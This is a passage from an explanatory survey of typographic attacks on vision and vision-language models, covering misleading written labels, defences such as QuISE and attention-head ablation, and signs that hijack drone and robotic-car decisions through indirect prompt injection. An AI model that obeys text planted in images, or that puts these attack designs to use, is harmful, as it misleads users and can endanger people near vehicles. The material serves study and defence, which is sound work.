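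SCAM is also an easy test for these newer models, because its words are unrelated to the objects. A model that ignores an unrelated word on a sticky note can still accept a plausible false statement. Lu and colleagues also used pictures from SELF, a collection for which a vision-language model wrote misleading text to suit each picture and question. On these, Qwen2.5-VL scored 17.1%, InternVL3.5 4.5% and GPT-4.1 mini 54.8%.

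### Replacing the encoder

If generative models' errors come from the encoder, a more robust encoder should reduce them. Westerhoff and colleagues tested this by training a version of LLaVA 1.5 7B with CLIPA in place of OpenAI's encoder. The two encoders have similar designs but different training data and procedures. The handwritten words lowered CLIPA's zero-shot classification accuracy by 25 points and that of OpenAI's encoder by 65.

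| | Original LLaVA | LLaVA with CLIPA |
|---|---|---|
| SCAM, without the word | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| SCAM, handwritten word | 54.7% | 45.5% |
| SCAM, computer font | 51.6% | 46.1% |
| PAINT photographs | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| RTA-100 photographs | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| Questions about text (TextVQA) | 46.9% | 45.6% |

The handwritten word lowered the original's score by 42 points and the new version's by 44, so the more robust encoder no longer gave an advantage. The new version was also worse at recognising objects when there was no writing.

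This is probably because the two tests use different outputs of the encoder. Zero-shot classification measures how much the written word affects the single embedding of the whole picture. LLaVA uses the patch vectors, which may represent the letters just as clearly in both encoders. LLaVA's scores on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, were almost the same with either encoder, which fits this explanation.

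The experiment was small, with one language model and two encoders, and the training settings weren't tuned for the new encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Malik and colleagues in which an encoder trained on adversarial perturbations made LLaVA more robust, including to misleading text. Replacing the encoder can therefore help, but a good score for the encoder alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

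### Looking or reading

People decide whether to read the text in a scene based on the question they are asked. They read the sign above a shop's door when asked for the shop's name, but ignore it when asked for the door's colour. A generative model also receives the question, so it could do the same.

Lu and colleagues found that misleading text added to pictures causes errors mainly through its meaning. They asked Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision the same questions about 600 such pictures before and after changing the text. Average accuracy was 57.1% with the original text. Changes that kept the wording, such as blurring the text or using another font, raised it only to 64.6%. Changes that altered or removed the meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for pictures without added text.

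A second experiment, with 1,810 pictures, replaced the misleading text with words that varied in whether they could answer the question and whether they fitted the picture. If the question is about the colour of a door, for example, "red" could answer it and "window" could not.

Words that could not answer the question had little effect, whether or not they named something in the picture. When the new words were irrelevant to both the question and the picture, accuracy was close to the level without added text, and higher than under the original attack by 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.0 points for LLaVA-OneVision. When the words could answer the question, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher if they fitted the picture than if they did not.

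Part of this result is unsurprising, because a model asked for a colour is unlikely to answer "window". The large effect of Materzyńska and colleagues' random strings on CLIP showed that contrastive models lack even this protection. The question does seem to help generative models disregard irrelevant text.

The wording of the question does little to stop a model from choosing the written word when that word is a possible answer. Westerhoff and colleagues asked models what each SCAM photograph depicts, which most people would take to mean the object, yet LLaVA-Llama3 8B chose the written word for 60% of the photographs. Adding a sentence that warned the models about typographic attacks hardly changed the results.

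A more elaborate prompt, from Qraitem and colleagues, has the model check the picture for suspicious text or logos before answering. In Lu and colleagues' tests on four models, this raised overall accuracy by 2 to 12 points in three and lowered it by about one point in GPT-4.1 mini. It also turned 2% to 13% of correct answers into wrong ones.

Reading well does not necessarily make a model answer with the word written in the image. In the LLaVA 1.6 family, the 34B model answered 69.3% of TextVQA's questions about text correctly and the 7B model with Vicuna 63.8%, yet the 34B model was misled much less often on SCAM. The question therefore only partly determines whether a model looks or reads. It makes the correct choice possible, but the language model still has to make that choice, and the weaker models often fail to.

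### Intervening in the encoder

A defence can work inside the encoder or change the picture before it reaches the model. Liu and colleagues took the first approach in their training-free study. They searched for attention heads that respond to text in the encoders of seven generative models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, all released in 2025.

Many of these encoders have no class token, so the researchers applied their search to the patch in the top left corner, which may take over a similar role. They also could not redirect the class token's attention as they had in CLIP, so they set the output of the selected heads to zero for every patch.

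They tested the altered models on RIO-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, using multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy rose for all seven models, but only by 0.01 to 1.73 points. Gemma 3 4B gained the most, rising from 44.4% to 46.1%, while InternVL3.5 14B stayed at 53.1% when rounded. On pictures without misleading text, changes in accuracy ranged from −0.3 to +0.6 points.

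Liu and colleagues call these gains substantial, but they look small next to the 12 to 23 points that contrastive models gained on RTA-100 from the same search. The top left patch may be a poor substitute for the class token. Text may also reach the language model through heads in earlier layers, since the search covers only the last fifth of the encoder. If the language model makes most of the errors, as the LLaVA results suggest, changing a few heads in the encoder would have little effect.

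RIO-Bench was designed to test reading as well as robustness, but Liu and colleagues give no separate score for questions that require reading. Any harm from the intervention would most likely appear on those questions, because the selected heads can no longer pass information about text to any patch. The small changes on other questions are weak evidence of how much the intervention impairs reading.

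### Editing the text before answering

QuISE changes the picture and needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial assistants. The model first lists the text in the picture, and a text-recognition program locates it. The model then picks out any text that might influence its answer. A program replaces this text with a word unrelated to the question or the picture, then makes a second version with a different unrelated word.

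The model then answers the question for each edited picture. If it gives the same answer both times, and that answer is neither empty nor a refusal, QuISE accepts it. Otherwise, QuISE keeps the model's answer to the original picture.

Suppose the picture shows a clock and a note with the word "taxi", and the two replacements are "theory" and "method". If the user asks what object is in the picture, the model should answer "clock" both times, and QuISE accepts that answer. If the user asks what is written on the note, the model will answer "theory" for one picture and "method" for the other. Because the answers differ, QuISE returns to the correct original answer, "taxi".

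The table gives accuracy under attack before and after the defence. "All attacks" covers 8,558 pictures from SCAM, SELF and SceneTAP, a collection of misleading text that blends into the scene. More than half of the pictures come from SELF.

| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SELF | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7% → 98.6% | 17.1% → 63.7% | 46.8% → 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9% → 98.7% | 11.3% → 54.2% | 43.8% → 73.3% |
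| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7% → 95.6% | 4.5% → 39.2% | 33.2% → 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% → 99.7% | 54.8% → 76.7% | 72.7% → 85.8% |

QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused and introduced errors into about 1% or less of the answers that were right despite the attack. On clean photographs of aircraft, food and everyday objects, it introduced no errors into the 9,006 answers Lu and colleagues checked.

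QuISE lowers the model's score when the answer depends on reading. On 1,000 questions about text in ordinary pictures, Qwen2.5-VL with QuISE kept 80.5% of its original score. Accepting the answer to a single edited picture, rather than requiring two to agree, reduced that share to 40.5%. Requiring three to agree raised it to 83.2% but corrected slightly fewer errors.

The model can give the same answer for two edited pictures even when the original text was relevant. For example, if a user asks whether a shop is open and QuISE replaces the word "open" on its sign, the model may answer "no" for both edited pictures. QuISE also needs several extra requests to the model for each question, so it is slower and more expensive than answering directly.

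### Evidence and commands

In all these tests, the model treats the added text, such as a word on a note, as evidence about what is in the picture. A model can also treat text in a picture as an instruction to follow. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes with the material the model is processing and not from the user. Text in images can also get around a model's safety training.

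A model can recognise everything in a scene correctly and still follow a sign it should ignore, so better recognition would not prevent that error.

Better reading may even make a model more susceptible to text placed in an image. Westerhoff and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kimura and colleagues that found this pattern, the opposite of the one among the LLaVA models. Kimura and colleagues tested commands, writing a different task in the picture to see whether the model would carry it out. A model has to read a command well to follow it, whereas a single legible word is enough for a false label.

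### Signs for drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues tested both uses of text on systems that let a language model make decisions for a vehicle. They used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B in three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, another drone had to find a particular police car, and a self-driving car had to choose its next action. They also tested a small robotic car that had to stop for an obstacle.

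The table shows how often the model gave the output the attacker wanted. The first three rows give results for pictures the researchers had not used when designing the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof (edited pictures) | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car (edited pictures) | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
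| Driving (edited pictures) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, printed sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The study's introduction gives a success rate of 95.5% for the police car task, but the highest rate in its results for that task is 92.5%.

The experiments used no real drones or full-sized cars. For the first three tasks, the researchers digitally added the signs to images. They also ran the landing task as a continuous flight in a simulator, where the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign but went to the unsafe one in 92% of runs with the sign. Only the tests with the small robotic car used printed signs and a real camera. In those tests, the researchers photographed the scene from the car under different conditions and recorded which command the model gave.

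Only some of the signs were commands, although the study's name is short for "Command Hijacking against embodied AI". The signs in the driving tasks were instructions to the vehicle. The sign on the roof carried a false claim about safety, and the one on the decoy car misidentified the car, so these two worked as evidence.

In one driving example, GPT-4o described the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then told the robotic car to proceed, citing the sign. The model had detected the danger, so it failed by giving the sign's text too much weight.

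GPT-4o did far worse here than on SCAM, where a handwritten word lowered its accuracy by less than three points. The tasks help explain the difference, because a car has to obey road signs and a drone looking for a police car has good reason to read the markings on it. The difficulty is telling which text to trust. GPT-4o also followed the signs more often than the smaller InternVL did, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better reading.

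These rates are for signs that the researchers had optimised. With signs from an earlier method, GPT-4o chose the unsafe roof in only 6% of the pictures used to design the attack. In the robotic car tests without an attack, the researchers removed the sign instead of using a blank one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change was due to the text.

### A household robot that picks up the wrong object

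Some robots use a contrastive model to identify objects, without a language model to check the result. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied such a robot in a simulated home. The robot had to find an object, pick it up and take it to a given place, while a sticker with the object's name on it lay elsewhere in the home.

The unmodified robot software identifies objects with the detector DETIC, which Iranmanesh and Liu describe as not susceptible to written words. They added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on it. DETIC still located the objects, but CLIP compared a cropped image of each one with the name of the requested object. The robot treated the object with the highest cosine similarity as its goal if that similarity exceeded 0.28.

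The researchers chose this threshold because the requested object scored between 0.28 and 0.30, while other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the object's name scored about as high as the object itself, so no threshold could separate the two.

Without a sticker, the robot completed only 10 of the initial 1,199 tasks and failed at the last step, putting the object down, in another 49. Restricting the test to these 59 tasks made it easier to attribute a failure to the sticker. With the sticker, the robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of them, or 67.8%.

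In 37 of those 40 cases, the "wrong object" was the sticker itself. In the other three, the sticker was visible behind a knife, and the robot picked up the knife. The study therefore shows that written words can divert the robot, but the robot rarely mistook one household item for another. All the tests ran in simulation, where grasp success depended on distance to the object and physical contact was not modelled.

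The error could also persist after the sticker was out of view, because the robot stored each object's label in a map of the home and did not check it again. In several cases the robot saw the sticker, explored elsewhere and later returned to pick it up, relying on the stored label. Rechecking the object before grasping it would give the robot a chance to correct the mistake, but only if the second check did not depend on the same CLIP score.

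## Models trained in other ways, and people

Goh and colleagues wrote that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons, but they tested the attacks only on CLIP. Checking the claim requires models that lack these neurons or acquired them in another way. People are also a useful comparison because they link words with things but rarely mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod.

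### Classifiers and encoders trained without captions

In Wang, Jia and colleagues' tests, ImageNet classifiers almost never chose the category written on the photograph, while CLIP models often did. ImageNet classifiers also recognise drawings much less well than CLIP does. Both differences fit the trade-off OpenAI suggested, but they may be unrelated, because training on ImageNet's labelled photographs does little to teach a model either to read or to recognise drawings.

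Meta's DINO family of image encoders helps separate them. These models learn from images without captions or labels. During training, one network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself when the two receive different crops of the same picture. When Oquab and colleagues introduced DINOv2, they trained a linear classifier on its features using ImageNet photographs. Their largest model scored about 79% on ImageNet-R and 63% on ImageNet Sketch, compared with 88% and 66% for a large OpenCLIP model.

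Misleading words in images seem to have little effect on DINOv2. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, found that the meaning of added words did not affect DINOv2's predictions. It also reports that Jalali and colleagues found that DINOv2's embeddings group pictures by what they show rather than by the words written on them. The lack of a text encoder does not explain this resistance, because Goh and colleagues' attacks on CLIP also worked when a linear classifier replaced the text encoder.

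DINOv2 therefore seems to link photographs with drawings almost as well as a contrastive model does, without linking either to written words. This counts against the idea that recognising drawings makes a model vulnerable to text. However, the evidence comes from separate studies, and no published test seems to give the same caption-free encoders both misleading labels and drawings and compare them with contrastive models of equal accuracy.

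### Words in DINOv3

Gjølbye and colleagues found that two newer models, DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B, do relate written words to their meanings, although they too learned from images alone. The researchers wrote 1,481 words and names, and 80 made-up words, on the same 96 photographs. For each picture with a word, they made a control in which a patch of scrambled texture replaced the letters. They then computed a direction for each word:

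$$\hat\tau_w=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\big[f(x_s\oplus w)-f(x_s\oplus\tilde w_s)\big],\qquad \tau_w=\hat\tau_w-\underset{v}{\text{mean}}\;\hat\tau_v$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, $x_s\oplus w$ is photograph $s$ with word $w$ on it, and $x_s\oplus\tilde w_s$ is its control. Subtracting the average over all words removes the response common to them, such as the response to lettering in general.

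The researchers also computed a direction for each ImageNet category by subtracting the average embedding over all 1,000 categories from the average embedding of that category's photographs. If the model links the word "tiger" with tigers, the word's direction and the category's direction should have a high cosine similarity. For this comparison, they used 200 category names and subtracted the average over those names only.

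The table shows how often the right match was among the ten nearest candidates. The candidates were all the other words for capitals and synonyms, and the 1,000 categories for photographs.

| Model | Country to capital | Word to synonym | Word to photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained vision transformer | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| DINOv2-G | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| DINOv3-L | 11.7% | 1.3% | 12.0% |
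| DINOv3-H | 60.0% | 6.0% | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 60.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% |
| CLIP ViT-Base | 55.0% | 20.0% | 85.5% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-Base | 18.3% | 6.0% | 63.0% |

For more than half of the 200 names, DINOv3-H placed the word nearest to the correct category. Writing in the category photographs does not explain this, since the average similarity between a word and its category fell only from 0.234 to 0.230 when the researchers used only photographs without detected text. Similar spelling does not explain the capitals either, because "Germany" and "Berlin" share few letters.

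A model trained only on images can still learn about language from writing in those images. DINOv3's training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, many of which may contain writing. A model could learn to connect "tiger" with tigers from posts that show both, and "Germany" with "Berlin" from posts in which both words appear. Gjølbye and colleagues do not determine where DINOv3's link between words and photographs comes from. They also cannot explain why the link is stronger in DINOv3-H than in DINOv3-7B, the larger model from which Meta's researchers distilled it. DINOv2-G has more than a billion parameters and shows no sign of the link, so size alone does not produce it.

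If Goh and colleagues are right, DINOv3-H has what a typographic attack requires. Such an attack might still fail, because the cosine between two directions doesn't measure how far the word moves the embedding. A model could have a direction for "pizza" that points towards photographs of pizza and still correctly classify a chihuahua labelled "pizza", because the word moves the embedding only slightly. Across the 14 image models in the study, the response common to all the words typically made up 88% of the total response to lettering, measured by squared length. It made up 93% in DINOv2-G but only 27% in CLIP, so the particular word accounts for most of CLIP's response and very little of DINOv2-G's.

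The main experiments do not include an attack of this kind. A suitable test would be to train a linear classifier on DINOv3's features, add misleading words to the photographs and count how often the classifier chooses the written category. If the link between words and things causes the error, DINOv3-H should make it more often than DINOv2-G.

### The same pictures with and without captions

CLIP and the DINO models also differ in their training images, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of captions. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one CLIP and one DINO model on the same 10 million pictures from DataComp, with the same ViT-Base design and number of passes through the data, but only CLIP received the captions. With a linear classifier, the two models reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO.

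The researchers then looked for pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. The pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same text, even when their styles differed. Those that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style. Captions therefore seem to strengthen both parts of abstraction, across styles and across words. But the method selects extreme cases, and a cosine of 0.8 may mean something different in each model.

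CLIP also did better at reading text when Liu, Zhang and colleagues used each encoder in LLaVA. On questions about text in pictures, LLaVA scored 47.5% with CLIP and 40.0% with DINO, while its scores on most other kinds of question were about the same. A DINO encoder trained on only 10 million pictures can therefore give LLaVA some information about writing.

On ImageNetV2, which consists of new photographs, the two encoders were again almost equal, at 53.0% and 53.5%. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that robustness to new photographs comes from the images, not the captions. The researchers did not test the two encoders on sketches, renditions or misleading labels. They would suit such a test well, because any difference between them would have to come from the captions or the training objective.

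Another way to separate reading from recognition is to follow a single model through its training. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (Park, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the ability to recognise image content grew gradually from the start of contrastive training, while the ability to read appeared late and abruptly. Comparing versions of the model from before and after that point could show whether vulnerability to misleading words appears along with reading. The filtered-data models that did well on SCAM after little training suggest that it might, but those models also recognised few objects.

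Reading can also depend more on how a word looks than on what it means. Wang and Ma compared pairs of synonyms, which look different, with pairs of similar-looking words that have different meanings. In the later layers of vision-language models, accuracy on meaning improved largely because the models got better at telling similar spellings apart. The models separated words clearly by meaning only in the final block. Gjølbye and colleagues found a similar pattern in CLIP and the two large DINOv3 models, where the representations of countries came close to those of their capitals only in the last two of the depths they measured. The link between a word and its meaning forms late in the network, whether or not the model learned from captions.

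### A language model connected to an image encoder

Abstraction might also begin on the language side. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that joins GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to BEIT, an image encoder trained without language. The system came from *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022). A single linear layer converts BEIT's 196 patch vectors into inputs for GPT-J, which then generates a caption. Only this layer was trained on captioned images, and GPT-J's weights stayed fixed.

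Most of the translation into words must happen inside GPT-J rather than in the linear layer. If the layer did all the translating, it would turn a patch that shows a horse into the vector for the word "horse", and the words nearest to its outputs would describe the picture. The researchers looked up these words and scored them with CLIPScore, a measure of how well a text fits a picture. The words scored 19.17, no better than words near random vectors (19.22), while GPT-J's captions scored 23.62.

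The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible. They scored neuron $k$ for its effect on a caption word $c$ by

$$g_{k,c}=Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

where $Z_k$ is the neuron's output on an image patch and $y_c$ is the score that GPT-J gives to the word. The product is large if the neuron is active and a change in its output would strongly affect the word. For example, if the output is 3 and each extra unit of output raises the word's score by 0.2, the neuron's score is 0.6, which estimates how much the word would lose if the neuron were switched off.

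One neuron in layer 14 was active on the parts of pictures that showed horses, and its output weights promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the caption word by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. Part of this difference is to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the high-scoring neurons for their effect on that word. Switching off neurons that scored highly for a different word would have been a harder test.

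Because GPT-J's weights never changed, a neuron that promotes several words about horses must have grouped them before the system received any pictures. This supports Goh and colleagues' suggestion that CLIP's abstract features reflect topics that language models already learn. It also means that neither a contrastive loss nor joint training of the two main networks is necessary for such features. The linear layer still needed captions to learn where to send each kind of picture.

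Schwettmann and colleagues call a neuron "multimodal" if it turns the content of a picture into related words. They do not show that the same neuron responds to a drawing of a horse or to a picture of the word "horse", as CLIP's Spider-Man neuron does for Spider-Man. Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map can generally pass what an image encoder represents to the language model. If BEIT does not represent the meaning of written words, GPT-J is unlikely to be misled by them, whatever neurons it has. So a system might have multimodal neurons in Schwettmann and colleagues' sense and still resist typographic attacks. This also seems to be untested.

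### Image generators and audio models

Text-to-image models work in the opposite direction, producing a picture from the user's words. Azuma and Matsui's example with "peas" and "corn" is a typographic attack in reverse. Writing "peas" in a picture raises its CLIP similarity to the prompt, so a generator guided by CLIP often adds the word. This error requires an image encoder that recognizes written words, so it need not occur in generators that use only CLIP's text encoder.

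Struppek and colleagues traced a weakness in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion to the text encoder. They replaced single letters in prompts with look-alikes from other scripts, such as a Greek omicron for the letter "o". The prompts looked the same to a person, but the generated pictures shifted towards the culture associated with the other script.

The change to the prompt is hard to see, like an adversarial perturbation, but its effect has a recognisable meaning. A Greek letter is weak evidence that a text is related to Greece. The region neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to foreign scripts in a similar way. In both cases the model treats a script as a sign of a place, which is a form of abstraction.

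Training with images may not be what causes the effect, since a language model trained only on text could also learn that Greek letters go with Greek subjects. Separating the two explanations would require two versions of the same generator, one with CLIP's text encoder and one with an encoder trained only on text. No such controlled comparison seems to exist.

A spoken word in a recording is the counterpart of a written label in an image. A contrastive model for sound and text learns to match recordings with descriptions. If a recording contains a barking dog and a voice that says "cat", the model might choose "cat", because descriptions of recordings can refer either to the sounds or to what people say in them. A controlled test would combine the same sounds with a matching word, a conflicting word and speech played backwards, which keeps the sound of a voice but removes the meaning. Nobody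 seems to have published such a test, so it is unclear whether spoken words override sounds as written words override objects.

An audio model may also represent how words sound without linking them to meanings. Gjølbye and colleagues tested the speech encoder w2v-BERT 2.0 on recordings of the same vocabulary. It never placed a capital among the ten words nearest to its country, although it found words that differed by one letter 45% of the time. This encoder groups words mainly by how they sound, and training on descriptions could change that.

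### The Stroop effect and labelled pictures

People also have trouble ignoring words. In 1935 the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop asked people to name the ink colours of 100 printed words, each naming a colour other than that of its ink, such as "red" in green ink. They took 110 seconds on average, compared with 63 seconds to name the colours of 100 squares. Reading the words aloud took hardly any longer in conflicting ink than in black, 43 seconds against 41. Words therefore disrupt the naming of colours far more than colours disrupt reading. Stroop had people correct their mistakes as they went, so some of the extra time came from corrections.

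In a related task, picture-word interference, people name a drawing that has a word printed on it. An unrelated word typically delays them by tens of milliseconds. A word from the same category, such as "dog" on a drawing of a cat, usually delays them more. They still name the drawing correctly in the great majority of cases.

Written words do not override pictures in every task, even in skilled readers. Glaser and Düngelhoff found in 1984 that the pattern of interference reversed when people had to give the category, such as "animal", instead of the name. Pictures then interfered with categorising words, while words hardly interfered with categorising pictures.

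Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a version of the Stroop task, in which it had to identify mislabelled colours by zero-shot classification. CLIP had a very high error rate. They noted that CLIP, unlike people, cannot slow down on harder items to compensate.

In both CLIP and people, a word that the task does not require still affects the response when it names a possible answer. This makes CLIP's error look less strange, since reading has become automatic for people too. But similar results do not show that the same process produces them.

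Response times and error rates also measure different things. A slow but correct answer shows that the word interfered with the task without changing the answer. CLIP takes the same time for every picture, but its scores could reveal the same kind of interference. Suppose "red" leads "green" by 0.03 in cosine similarity when no word is present, and by 0.01 when the patch carries the word "green". With CLIP's logit scale of 100, the odds for "red" fall from about 20 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, though the answer is still right. Comparing this drop across words would resemble Stroop's measurement more closely than counting errors would. People could also answer under time pressure, which usually makes them less accurate.

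The clearest problem with the comparison is that people in these experiments are told to name the ink or the object. CLIP receives a picture and a list such as "red", "green" and "blue", with no instruction to ignore the writing. Both the ink and the word match something on the list, so an answer that is wrong for the experimenter's purpose may still fit what CLIP was given.

According to *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), CLIP could tell the object from the writing when the labels mentioned both, such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it". This confirms that the embedding still contains information about the object, but it is weaker evidence that CLIP followed an instruction. Yamada and colleagues' explanation for purple lemons would predict the same choice, because a label that mentions both "cat" and "dog" accounts for more of the picture than one that mentions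 only "dog". Writing such labels also requires knowing in advance which word the picture contains, while people in a Stroop experiment don't need to be told the word beforehand.

Some generative assistants receive a question along with the picture and still often choose the written word, so a missing instruction cannot explain every error of this kind.

Concept cells in the human brain also link people with their written names. If a shared response to things and their names made misreadings unavoidable, people would call mislabelled objects by the wrong name far more often than they do. People's behaviour shows that a system can link words with things and still identify the thing when the task calls for it. But concept cells lie in a region involved in memory and may play no part in naming a colour or an object, so they don't show how people keep words and things apart.
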